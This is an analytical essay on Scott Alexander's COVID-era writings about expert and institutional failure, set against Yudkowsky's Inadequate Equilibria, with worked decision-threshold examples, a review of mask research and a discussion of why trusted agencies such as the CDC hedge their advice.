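# Scott Alexander's COVID essays on expert failure, and what they imply for pessimism about institutions and AI

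## The two essays and the book they are compared with

In 2020 and 2021 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published two essays that offer different explanations of why health agencies, journalists and the experts they relied on handled COVID-19 badly. Both essays bear on how far anyone should trust such institutions with a danger that has not yet arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had already worked on a closely related question in his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017).

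"Scott Alexander" is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In 2009 he founded the discussion forum LessWrong, where Alexander also wrote. Both men belong to a loose network of people who call themselves the rationalist community and try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct their own biases. They are allies, which is relevant when one of them judges the other's work.

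### The two essays

Alexander posted *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) on 14 April 2020, in response to a Vox article asking what had gone wrong with media coverage of the virus. He argues that the pandemic was too hard to forecast in February for anyone to deserve much blame for missing it, and that the real fault was treating the danger as unreal until it was proven. In his view, the people who did well were no better at prediction but saw that even a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe justified preparing for one.

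The second essay, *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* (2021), grew out of a small database of psychiatric information that Alexander had put online. Readers kept asking him to add another side effect or warning, and he began to see how a large medical site could end up useless. He had also been debating technocracy with the economist Glen Weyl, and readers kept asking him whether they should listen to experts. He argues that an independent blogger has an easier task than a prominent official, because the blogger only has to be right, while the official may be perfectly able to reach the right answer but must also placate politicians, lobbies and potential litigants to keep the job.

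Neither essay names *Inadequate Equilibria* or makes an argument about AI. The first mentions Yudkowsky once, in a list of people who got the virus right that Alexander quotes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It also links at the end to Alexander's review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to human survival. In the second, Alexander blames "Moloch", his old name for competitive pressure that crowds out every other aim, which Yudkowsky had borrowed for a chapter title. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *What are some real life inadequate equilibria* linked the book to the pandemic more directly by listing COVID vaccine distribution as an example. Alexander has written a good deal about AI elsewhere, and in 2025 he co-wrote the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, but any conclusion about AI drawn from these two essays is an inference made outside them, by him or by someone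 else.

### When can an outsider know better?

Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the book as a meditation on when, if ever, a person may reasonably act as if they know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky starts from the economists' idea of an efficient market. If a $20 bill seems to have lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, it is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people who would like $20 have walked past it. Similarly, a trader who finds a small systematic error in share prices can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading removes the error. Yudkowsky therefore defers to the stock market without embarrassment and tells the reader to do the same.

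Most of society lacks this mechanism. When nobody gains by correcting a mistake, it can go uncorrected for decades even though it is easy to see, and an outsider who notices it need not be a genius or a crank. An inadequate equilibrium is a stable situation in which a system keeps producing a bad result that many people can see, because no one who could fix it would gain by doing so. Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three categories.

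One is that the people who decide do not benefit from deciding well. A central banker whose policy adds a trillion dollars to the economy receives no bonus. In his review of the book, *Book Review: Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Alexander extends this to any error that nobody can profit from correcting, such as overpriced houses. Investors cannot easily bet against houses, so if a tenth of them expect prices to soar and the rest expect a crash, the optimistic tenth will keep bidding prices up.

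Knowledge may also fail to spread because the people who have it cannot prove that they do. Yudkowsky's example is a feeding solution for babies who must be fed through a vein because they cannot digest food. In Alexander's summary, the only formula with American approval contained the wrong fats, about a third of the babies who received it died of brain or liver damage, and the right fats were cheap. The few doctors who understood this could warn people, but so could everyone with a grievance or a quack theory, and the public could not tell them apart. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the used-car buyer who cannot trust a seller's word that a car is sound, since the seller of a bad car (a "lemon") would say the same. Alexander guesses that of perhaps ten thousand affected parents, a tenth would research the condition and a tenth of those would pick out the true warning from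 the false ones, leaving a hundred people to press the Food and Drug Administration to act.

The last heading covers traps that no one can escape by acting alone. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is already making the best available choice, given what everyone else is doing. Some of these equilibria are bad for everyone. Alexander uses Facebook as an example. Its users may all dislike it and prefer a better network, but each of them stays because the others are there, and anyone who switched alone would find the better network empty.

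Aaronson admired this part of the book but questioned how often anyone needs it. He estimates that in his own fights with bureaucracies, he traced the problem about two thirds of the time to a single official who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to. His doubt is serious because bad incentives and bad thinking can produce the same outcome, and an observer who has learned to look for incentives will tend to find them. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), where he says that a sloppy reader will detect inadequacy on every search, "whether or not it’s there".

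### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with a case that Yudkowsky calls cherry-picked. In a footnote to an earlier paper, he had called Japan's monetary policy "utterly deranged" because its central bank was creating too little money. A friend who read the draft asked how he knew this. Japan had an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavily regulated markets, any of which might explain its slump. Yudkowsky replies in the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), that he had not worked out the criticism himself. He had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and judged that the economists were right and the Bank was wrong. This was not implausible given the Bank's situation. Investors could see the error, but they could not make money by pointing it out because share prices already reflected it, and only the Bank's governors could change the policy.

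This explains why nobody made the governors get it right, but not why they would prefer to get it wrong, particularly when, as Yudkowsky notes, the Japanese government was pressing them to change course. Alexander's review supplies a motive. Central bankers care about prestige, and their profession regards tight money as virtuous and loose money as reckless. He illustrates this with a table that scores the outcomes for the banker, using points he admits he made up.

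| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Let *p* be the probability of a boom. A banker who keeps money tight can expect 10*p* points, and one who loosens it can expect 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Tight money is ahead by 10(1 − *p*), which is positive unless a boom is certain. At even odds, tight money scores 5 and loose money 0; at a 90 per cent chance of a boom, they score 9 and 8. Tight money is never the worse choice for the banker, because both policies earn equal credit in a boom and only the unorthodox banker is blamed in a collapse.

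The calculation uses the same *p* for both policies, although the complaint against the Bank was that loose money would make a boom more likely. Alexander does not mention this problem. Suppose the chance of a boom is 30 per cent under tight money and 60 per cent under loose. The banker then expects 3 points from tight money and 2 from loose, and will refuse a policy that doubles the chance of a boom. If the chance under loose money is 70 per cent, the banker expects 4 points from it and will choose it. (In general, the banker does better with loose money once its chance of success exceeds the midpoint between the tight-money chance and certainty.) So Alexander goes too far when he concludes that everybody, including the bankers, could know the right policy and still have nothing to gain by adopting it. With his payoffs, a banker who was sure that loose money would work would choose it. The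 payoffs do explain why a banker with ordinary doubts would not act, even though this does great harm to everyone else.

In 2013 the Bank changed course. Under pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and led by a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, it set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been trending downward, promptly grew by 2.3 per cent, and he takes this as confirmation. Alexander repeats the story in his review.

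The official data do not support this account. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) finds that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. Output grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change of trend afterwards. Inflation did not settle at the Bank's 2 per cent target either. Barnett objects that Yudkowsky misread the episode and repeatedly cited it as proof that he could know better than experts. Barnett does not think the Bank was wrong to print money.

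The Bank has since published its own assessment, which concluded that a decade of easing had shifted expectations of inflation somewhat but had failed to anchor inflation at 2 per cent (Kihara and Yamazaki, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, Reuters, 2024). It put the gain to output at between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). That range calls for some caution because the Bank was assessing its own policy, and Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) observes that the Bank's past studies have generally favoured its past policy. A fair reading is that looser money probably helped, but by too little to show up as a break in the trend. Yudkowsky's account of the governors' incentives could still be right, because it never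 depended on the size of the gain. But he has lost his main example for the further claim that a careful amateur can tell which experts are right and then watch events confirm it.

### Deference and its uses

That further claim belongs to the last part of the book, where Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the view that one should defer to experts or to the majority and distrust one's own reasons for thinking one knows better. He quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed to adopt the majority opinion on most issues unless he had strong reasons not to. The main argument for modesty is that disagreement is symmetrical. You think the other side reasons badly because its conclusion looks wrong to you, but your conclusion looks equally wrong to them, so disagreement alone cannot show which of you is the better judge. Yudkowsky answers that people should spend most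 of their effort on the question itself, such as Japanese interest rates or infant nutrition, and less on agonising over their own competence. He adds that he has not seen modest people outperform anyone, and would take modesty more seriously if he had.

Alexander called *Inadequate Equilibria* a great book, urged his readers to get it, and credited Yudkowsky with a set of concepts for explaining how things stay bad under so much pressure to improve. But he found the attack on modesty "the biggest disappointment". He thought Yudkowsky was looking for the benefits of deference in the wrong place, because deference seldom produces triumphs but does protect people from expensive mistakes. Alexander's father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced that he had found a wonderful bargain. Each time, the family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it and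 that the people selling them were convincing liars. He still found the pitch persuasive, but he didn't buy. A search for great deeds accomplished through modesty would miss this sort of success, because the benefit was avoiding a bad purchase.

Alexander's second complaint is that Yudkowsky assumes his readers reason better than most people and can therefore trust their own sense of when to trust themselves. He compares this to a book of financial advice that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks, but comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. The advice may suit Buffett, but a deluded reader would feel just as sure that the package was meant for them.

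Alexander seems to have the better argument, though his and Yudkowsky's favourite examples conflict less than the two men suppose. Yudkowsky's most appealing story concerns his wife's severe winter depression. Ordinary light boxes had failed and he could find no study of much brighter light, so he strung up 130 bulbs at home for about $600. She improved, and if she hadn't, he would have lost $600. A time-share buyer can lose far more, and has just spent an afternoon with a salesperson trained to persuade. Deference to experts is most useful where mistakes are serious and people are easily persuaded, so the case for deferring to a health agency depends on the decision. Wearing a mask before officials recommend it risks very little, while refusing a vaccine they do recommend may risk a great deal.

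The argument from COVID to AI is that institutions which failed in the pandemic will also fail to manage the risks of advanced AI. Anyone who accepts it has reason to discount official assurances about AI before any disaster has tested them, so it matters whether Alexander's explanations of the pandemic failures give grounds for expecting failures with AI.

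## Waiting for proof instead of weighing the odds

*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* responds to a Vox article that concluded journalists should get better at admitting what they do not know. Alexander thought this missed the problem. Early in 2020, the Washington Post had warned against an aggressive government response, the New York Times had run a piece called "The pandemic panic", and Vox had tweeted that this would not be a deadly pandemic. In reply to the usual complaint that journalists and their experts had predicted badly, Alexander says that nearly everyone did, including the people with the best forecasting records.

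Alexander cites the superforecasters, volunteers whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock picked out for their accuracy over many questions. On 20 February, he reports, they saw only a 3 per cent chance that the world would have 200,000 cases a month later, and it did. He also cites investors, who had money at stake and drove share prices to a record high on 12 February. He counts himself among those who missed the threat. He began preparing half-heartedly in mid-February and told his readers to prepare in early March, but he never publicly predicted a catastrophe, and he gives himself a B-minus.

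The market evidence is a little weaker than Alexander suggests. He writes that shares did not really plummet until mid-March, but the S&P 500 lost about 7.5 per cent between 14 and 25 February. One missed forecast also proves little about the forecasters, since things with a 3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But the evidence is enough to support the modest conclusion Alexander needs, that a careful person in mid-February had no good grounds for being sure of a disaster.

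### Belief and decision

Alexander thinks the journalists and agencies went wrong even though nobody could have been sure, and he begins his explanation with a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of its regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death (cryonics) in the hope that a future civilisation would revive them. On average, the regular users put the chance of revival at 12 per cent, although outsiders assumed they must be wildly optimistic. A comparison group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 per cent.

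Alexander infers that the comparison group had rounded 15 per cent down to "probably won't work" and stopped there, while the regulars had asked whether a 12 per cent chance of a very long life was worth the price. The survey shows that people can give cryonics similar odds and make different decisions about it, but not that the regulars reasoned better, because people who agree on the odds may want different things. Someone who doesn't want to wake up among strangers in a distant century can give cryonics a 15 per cent chance of working and turn it down without making a mistake.

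Alexander illustrates the difference with Goofus and Gallant, the badly behaved and well-behaved boys in an American children's comic strip. Goofus treats a new idea as false until someone proves it. Gallant estimates how likely the idea is to be true and weighs the advantages and disadvantages of acting on it. Alexander writes that most people behaved like Goofus in February. They said there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases. He compares this to staying calm about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away.

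Alexander wants journalists to ask the experts how confident they are, but he does not want them to overrule doctors. He is a psychiatrist, and he thinks one reporter's attempt to correct psychiatry went painfully wrong. He doubts that anyone could honestly have put the risk of a disaster elsewhere below 10 per cent once Wuhan was locked down and unable to bury its dead. He thinks a 10 per cent chance of hundreds of thousands of deaths should have been the headline.

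### The action threshold

The essay contains no formula, but the argument follows a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss that a precaution would avoid if the disaster came, and *C* the cost of the precaution, which has to be paid either way. The precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the action threshold, the probability of a disaster above which a precaution is worth its cost.

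Suppose a city can ban large gatherings at a cost of $50 million in lost business, and an early ban would save $1 billion if an epidemic arrived. The ban is worth its cost on average if the chance of an epidemic is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, it saves $100 million on average, twice its cost. An official who correctly judges that an epidemic is unlikely would still be wrong to refuse the ban for that reason.

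At a 3 per cent risk, however, the same ban saves only $30 million on average, and the city should not impose it. This is a problem for the essay, which uses the superforecasters' 3 per cent to show that prediction was hard and then argues from risks of 10 or 20 per cent. The figures can be reconciled, because the 3 per cent was for 200,000 cases within a month, a narrower event than an eventual catastrophe. But Alexander has Gallant consult prediction markets and top experts, whose estimates in February might well have been below 10 per cent. The case for acting would then depend on the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution, and Alexander estimates neither.

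The rule also assumes that the precaution works. If it works only with probability *q*, the condition becomes *p* × *q* × *L* > *C*. The city's threshold rises to 6.25 per cent if *q* is 80 per cent, and to 12.5 per cent if *q* is 40 per cent, in which case a 10 per cent risk no longer justifies the ban. Alexander moves from a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to a 10 or 20 per cent chance that quarantine and distancing would avert it, but these are equal only if the measures are certain to succeed.

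People can often wait, learn more and decide later, though a further assumption here is that they must act now or never. When delay does little harm, waiting for proof is a sensible habit. In an epidemic, infections multiply during the wait, so by the time proof arrives it is too late to prevent much of the harm that earlier action could have avoided.

### Masks and the demand for trials

Alexander's other main example is the official advice against masks. Doctors distrust any treatment that has not passed randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives it, and with good reason. Observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, but randomised trials found that it raised the risk. And quacks always have a common-sense story about why their remedy should work. Alexander thinks the strict standard is defensible in ordinary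 medicine.

To show how far it can go, he quotes a parody that Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published in the BMJ in 2003. They report that no randomised trial has ever tested parachutes, and suggest that the strictest believers in trials volunteer for one, with placebo parachutes for half of them. (Researchers did later run a parachute trial. The volunteers jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, and the parachutes made no difference.)

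Masks were similarly hard to test, because nobody could ethically send unmasked people into an epidemic. *Face Masks*, which Alexander posted in March 2020, reviewed the evidence that did exist. At a Hanoi hospital during the SARS outbreak of 2003, three of the four workers who fell ill had not worn masks, compared with only one of the 26 who stayed well. On a flight that carried swine flu from New York to China, none of the nine passengers who caught it had worn a mask, while 47 per cent of the 32 who did not catch it had. Trials in households with a flu patient found no benefit from asking the family to wear masks, but only about a fifth of those asked did so with any consistency. Three research teams also counted only the people who had followed instructions, and all three found a benefit, though those people may also have washed their hands more.

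Alexander first suspected that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was lying about masks to keep them available for hospitals. He withdrew the charge and apologised when he found that the agency had given the same advice during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, long before any shortage. His new explanation was that when medical experts call something "not effective", they may mean only that nobody has proved an effect, just as a court's "not guilty" can mean only that nobody proved guilt.

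The earlier advice shows that the shortage did not create the policy, but the shortage may still have played a part when officials repeated the policy in 2020. Alexander admitted in March that he had found no document giving the CDC's reasons and was unsure he had guessed them correctly. In the essay, a few weeks later, he presents the guess as what happened. The conduct of the World Health Organization, which declined to recommend masks for the public until June 2020, is better evidence for his guess. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the WHO cited the lack of randomised trials in the community, along with a fear that masks would give people a false sense of security.

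Alexander's Gallant would have put the chance that masks work at maybe 80 per cent and worn one. But Alexander says this would give an 80 per cent chance of stopping a deadly pandemic. That is a far stronger claim, because masks could work by preventing one infection in ten and still not stop the pandemic.

### What later research found

Researchers have since measured small effects from masks. Abaluck and colleagues studied 342,183 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages, and promoted masks and handed them out free in half of the villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and the share of people with both symptoms and a positive antibody test fell from 0.76 to 0.68 per cent, a relative drop of about 9 per cent. That is eight fewer cases per 10,000 people over about two months, although the true number was probably higher because most people with symptoms refused the blood test. Surgical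 masks cut cases by 11 per cent, while the result for cloth masks was compatible with no effect. People in the villages with more masks also kept further apart, contrary to the fear that masks would create a false sense of security.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled this trial with others in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023). People in the mask groups had 0.95 times the risk of a flu-like or COVID-like illness, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.09, and 1.01 times the risk of an infection confirmed in the laboratory. Many commentators said this showed that masks don't work, which Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called misleading in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She explained that the trials had tested programmes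 that encourage people to wear masks, and that many of those people did not wear them. Alexander had raised the same distinction in 2020, when he wondered whether the CDC was judging its advice by whether the public would follow it.

A Norwegian trial gave a clearer result, but on a less reliable measure. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking adults to wear masks in public for two weeks reduced self-reported respiratory symptoms by 3.2 percentage points. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection* gives the rates as 9 per cent with masks and 12 per cent without. However, people who know they are wearing a mask may be less likely to report symptoms, and Solberg and colleagues found no significant effect on COVID-19 itself.

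Reviewers still disagree about how to read the evidence on masks. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2026) counted about 300 studies of masks, only 26 of them randomised trials, and 66 systematic reviews with seemingly opposing conclusions. The paper blames some of the conflict on reviewers who discarded observational studies or scored them mechanically. Greenhalgh is a participant in the dispute. She led an earlier review that, she told the University of Oxford, "confirms that masks work".

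Ratnayake (2026), one of her co-authors, makes a serious version of the parachute joke in *Mechanisms Matter*, which examines trials that compared surgical masks with respirators, which fit tightly and filter finer particles. In two of the trials, health workers put on either kind only when they came within a metre or two of a patient who seemed ill. That makes sense if large droplets carry the infection. But if fine particles drift around the ward, or patients without symptoms spread the disease, both groups breathe in the virus without a mask or respirator on, and the trial may find no difference even if respirators are much better. Someone who accepts only evidence from randomised trials is therefore still relying on assumptions about how a disease spreads.

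Alexander's 80 per cent figure has held up well if "work" means some reduction in infections, but the hope of stopping the pandemic with masks has not. His main point holds either way, because a precaution as cheap as a surgical mask can be worth taking for a small benefit. Health agencies eventually accepted this without the proof they had wanted. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Respiratory infectious diseases* (2024, updated October 2026) advises that masks can help reduce the spread of such diseases.

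### Did outsiders reason better?

A number of clever people with no training in epidemiology got the virus right. Alexander suggests that they may have put the probability no higher than the epidemiologists did, and simply reacted more sensibly to it. This is the essay's most interesting claim and its least supported, since he gives no probability from anyone in either group.

The best evidence for this comes from Aaronson's account of his own failure in *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the post from which Alexander took his list of successful outsiders. Aaronson recalls telling a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was the much greater risk. By the second half of the month he accepted that millions of people might die, but he took a few more weeks to act on that belief. A reader of the post described a similar failure, having worked out that the virus could kill three million Americans,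 found the figure crazy, and published a guess of 30,000 instead.

Another reader, David Karger, asked how many of the other unorthodox voices had been wrong. A list of people who were right will always look impressive if it is compiled afterwards. Aaronson answered that being right should still raise one's trust in a person, and left each reader to decide by how much. He added that many virologists and epidemiologists had been right very early, but they seldom held power at the CDC or the World Health Organization. The New York Times reported on 2 February that many leading experts thought a pandemic likely. The experts' knowledge was available, but institutions used it badly.

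The rationalist community was not clearly ahead either. Alexander singles out the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he met through the forum where he ran his cryonics survey, and thinks the connection is no coincidence. But people posting on LessWrong did not sound really worried until the second half of February. The most prominent post urging readers to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC had warned Americans that disruption to daily life might be severe and San Francisco had declared an emergency. Forum posts are an imperfect record, since some members were stocking up and cancelling gatherings earlier in the month. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, has credited the community with persuading him that policy had to change. His account is evidence of the community's influence, and perhaps of its good judgement, but it doesn't show that the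 community was early.

The forecasting record slightly favours outsiders over experts, though not individual bloggers. In March 2020, 18 experts on infectious disease were asked how many cases the United States would have reported by a date later that month. Their average answer was about 20,000, and the count was 122,653. Only three gave an 80 per cent confidence range that included the actual count. Metaculus, a website that pools and scores volunteers' forecasts, had not asked the same question. When a later survey allowed a direct comparison, the experts did somewhat better. Further rounds reversed this, and by late April and May generalist forecasters were usually ahead on questions about the following week. New policies take longer than a week to affect case counts, so a better feel for politics cannot explain the advantage. This counts against Alexander's suggestion that outsiders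 were better only at deciding. But these results come from large groups making scored forecasts once the pandemic was under way, so they are weak evidence about who saw it coming.

### False alarms

Alexander's clearest example of good judgement is the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called preparation a civic duty in February 2020. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a possible million cases by the end of that year. About 30,000 people caught it. Alexander does not count this as a failed prediction, because her point was that Ebola might become a catastrophe, and he adds that warnings like hers may have helped contain it. He treats Piper similarly. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic, but advised stocking up on essentials in case it did.

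This is consistent with the action threshold, since anyone who acts on 10 per cent risks should expect nine alarms in ten to be false. In the city described above, ten bans cost $500 million and the one that was needed saves $1 billion. But suppose that after nine needless bans people ignore the tenth and hold their parties at home, so that it saves only $400 million. The policy would then lose money, even though each decision looked reasonable when the city made it. Alexander does not account for this loss of trust. It matters to a health agency, which needs people to believe its next warning, and it was somewhat relevant in 2020, because SARS, swine flu, Ebola and Zika had all turned out less severe than the worst fears.

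Alexander's defence of Tufekci also makes her hard to assess. Someone who says that a disaster might happen is not refuted when it doesn't, and if the warning may have prevented the disaster, even a long run of false alarms proves nothing. The remedy is to attach a probability to each warning, as Alexander urges journalists to do. Over many warnings at 10 per cent, about one in ten should come true, unless the warnings change the outcome, but two epidemics are far too few to check this.

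### What this leaves of the book's thesis

On Alexander's account, COVID-19 does little to support the case against modest epistemology in Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*. If superforecasters and investors missed the pandemic along with the health agencies, the episode is weak evidence that outsiders can out-predict experts. If the danger was already plain by mid-February, that counts against Yudkowsky's advice not to second-guess the stock market, which was then near its peak.

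Following the essay requires less independence than following the book. A journalist who took Alexander's advice would accept the epidemiologists' probability and do only the last step, weighing it against the downsides of acting. That takes arithmetic and some nerve, but the journalist would not have to believe they understand viruses better than a virologist.

Yudkowsky also explains persistent failure differently, mainly by people's incentives. In the 2020 essay, Alexander blames doctors' reasoning, saying they applied a rule that works well in ordinary medicine to an emergency where it did harm. He doesn't appeal there to legal liability or to the public's difficulty in telling good experts from bad ones. If he is right, an agency could improve a good deal by teaching its staff to state probabilities and compare the harms of each option. But people who understood probability might still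 give the same bad advice if they could lose their jobs for being candid.

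## Why trusted experts say less than they know

In *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise*, Alexander discusses experts who may know the right answer but have reasons not to give it. He writes that over the previous year he had often seen the CDC, the WHO and the New York Times say one thing while a blogger he trusted said the opposite and turned out to be right. He thinks this happens because they are the sources everyone is told to trust, not because expertise is a sham.

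Expertise is legible if strangers can recognise it from a person's title, office or official standing, and illegible if only people who know the person's work well can recognise their good judgement. The word "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to describe societies that officials had simplified enough to count, tax and govern. Alexander's example of illegible expertise is Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogged about the pandemic and whom Alexander had known for ten years.

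### Aspirin, warfarin and the fear of lawsuits

Alexander reproduces WebMD's lists of side effects for two drugs, without naming them, and challenges anyone to tell from the lists which drug is more dangerous. Both lists include stomach trouble, many signs of bleeding, and an assurance that the reader's doctor has judged the benefit greater than the risk. One drug is aspirin, and the other is warfarin, a blood thinner that, by Alexander's figure, sends 40,000 people a year to emergency rooms. A careful reader might tell them apart by one small clue, since only the aspirin list describes serious bleeding as rare.

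Alexander blames legal liability. If WebMD called aspirin fairly safe, someone might take it carelessly and die, and if it called warfarin dangerous, someone might refuse it and die of the condition it treats. Either death could lead to a lawsuit. The result is defensive advice, worded to protect the adviser from lawsuits or blame rather than to inform.

Alexander's own database can be blunter than WebMD because it is small. A harm that affects one reader in a million will probably never affect one of his, while WebMD, he says, has a million readers a day. He isn't rich enough to be worth suing, and he has no boss to make him follow a standard procedure. But he would end up with another WebMD if he gave in to every reader who wanted another warning.

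He says the Food and Drug Administration over-warns too, listing almost anything that happened to people while they were taking a drug. Moderna had to tell the agency that lightning had struck a participant in its vaccine trial. Alexander guesses that the agency has a different motive, and that it takes every report seriously and leaves others to explain which ones matter because it fears looking arbitrary. He doesn't count needless warnings or compare publishers that face more legal risk with those that face less. A British prescriber gave a counterexample in the replies on Astral Codex Ten. The British National Formulary, a standard reference for prescribers, leaves out minor side effects that patients find in the leaflet with their medicine. So a prominent source can be selective, at least when it is written for professionals.

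### Being right and keeping the post

The director of the CDC has to worry about politicians more than lawyers. Alexander imagines her and Mowshowitz reading the same papers on whether the coronavirus spreads through the air. Mowshowitz sees which answer they support and says so on his blog. The director hears from a senator whose state's industries would go bankrupt if the CDC said it did, and from a congressman who will have her removed if the CDC raises another false alarm like the one over contaminated surfaces. She also owes a favour to a dean at Stanford, whose university produced one of the papers against airborne spread. She announces that the evidence is not quite strong enough and that the CDC will keep reviewing it.

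Alexander means this as a defence of her. He thinks she could be as accurate as Mowshowitz, and perhaps she is when deciding what precautions her own family should take. But if she ignores politics, someone who doesn't will replace her.

We can score her choice like the central banker's, again with made-up points. Suppose she gains 10 points for a correct announcement and loses 10 for a false alarm. Either way, she loses another *k* points for offending powerful people. If she waits, she scores 0.

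| Statement | Virus is airborne | Virus is not airborne |
|---|---|---|
| Announce airborne spread | 10 − *k* | −10 − *k* |
| Call the evidence inconclusive | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the virus is airborne, an announcement is worth 20*p* − 10 − *k* points on average, so she will make it only if *p* is greater than (10 + *k*)/20. If it would offend nobody, *k* is 0 and she speaks whenever she thinks the virus is more likely than not to be airborne. If *k* is 6, she must be more than 80 per cent sure, and if *k* is 10 or more, she stays quiet even when she is certain.

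Like the banker, the director is safest making the cautious choice, and the harm to the public does not count against her. Certainty would be enough to change the banker's choice, but it may not be enough for the director, because a true announcement hurts the senator's industries as much as a false one. The director also fears people outside her profession, whereas the banker wants the good opinion of other bankers.

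The table assumes that nobody punishes her for silence. Suppose she lost *b* points for keeping quiet about a virus that proved to be airborne. She would then speak once *p* exceeded (10 + *k*)/(20 + *b*). With *k* and *b* both at 10, that threshold is two-thirds, whereas without the penalty for silence she would never speak. False alarms do bring blame. *Unprepared* (Gilman and Lakoff, 2020) discusses the complaint that the WHO cried wolf over swine flu in 2009. Lakoff, a sociologist who studies health emergencies, did not know whether the memory of that complaint made the WHO hesitate in January 2020.

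### Why the better expert can't take over

Alexander thinks Mowshowitz would not be much use as director of the CDC. Mowshowitz might learn to play politics and lose his advantage, or he might offend so many people that President Biden would have to dismiss him. Biden might instead protect him and use up political support he needed for other things. One reader added that running the CDC takes managerial skill, which a good judge of evidence may not have.

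The public also cannot simply copy Alexander and trust Mowshowitz. Alexander can judge Mowshowitz because he has known him for years and thinks in a similar way. Someone else will put the same trust in a friend who says that the virus is fake and that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, is a Satanist. Both feel they have found a better source than the experts. Alexander thinks the experts look pretty good compared with the typical person who rejects their advice.

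Officials can also do things that a well-informed friend can't. Alexander's household locked down two weeks before the official order because a housemate had done her research. But most of their workplaces stayed open until the order came, and he kept hearing of schools that threatened to fail children whose parents kept them at home. The officials acted two weeks late, but he writes that everything would have stayed open without them.

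This is why he calls the system's "legibly mediocre" experts an achievement. He thinks it nearly always produces someone from the top half of the field, and sometimes from the top quarter. Few epidemiologists think vaccines don't work. Billions of dollars and Senate seats depend on what Fauci says, so Alexander finds it astonishing that the job went to someone with a decent grasp of epidemiology. He doesn't want to tear the system down, because he expects that the most ruthless power-seekers would run whatever replaced it.

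*Inadequate Equilibria* describes two causes that apply here. The director suffers for her candour while the public benefits, and the public can't tell Mowshowitz from a crank, which is the lemons problem. Alexander connects the two. The obvious way to solve the lemons problem is to have an authority tell everyone which experts to trust, which could have helped the parents whose babies were given the wrong feeding solution. But people have reason to threaten, flatter or sue an expert whom everyone trusts, so solving one problem creates the other. A new agency with better people would face the same pressure as soon as the public began to rely on it.

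The next day, Alexander described another obstacle on Astral Codex Ten. A journalist had told him that reporters could not write as frankly as Mowshowitz because they needed a recognised expert to quote. Experts usually can't approve their quotations before publication, and they fear that a reporter will turn a cautious doubt into an attack on their profession. Those who do speak keep to vague reassurance, which is hard to distort. Alexander relies on one anonymous correspondent for this, but it is a problem for his 2020 essay, in which he wanted reporters to ask experts how confident they were. An expert who fears being misquoted has good reason not to answer.

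### The slow acceptance of airborne spread

The story about the director is invented, and Alexander admits that his memory of bloggers beating experts may reflect selection bias, though he replies that it was the same few bloggers throughout and that he trusted them beforehand. But health agencies did have to decide what to say about airborne spread, and researchers have studied why they took so long.

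On 28 March 2020 the WHO declared that COVID-19 was not airborne and that saying otherwise was misinformation. In July it conceded that airborne spread was possible, and in April 2021 it conceded that aerosols, particles small enough to float, were important to the spread. The CDC accepted airborne spread on its website in September 2020, took the page down three days later, and accepted it again in May 2021.

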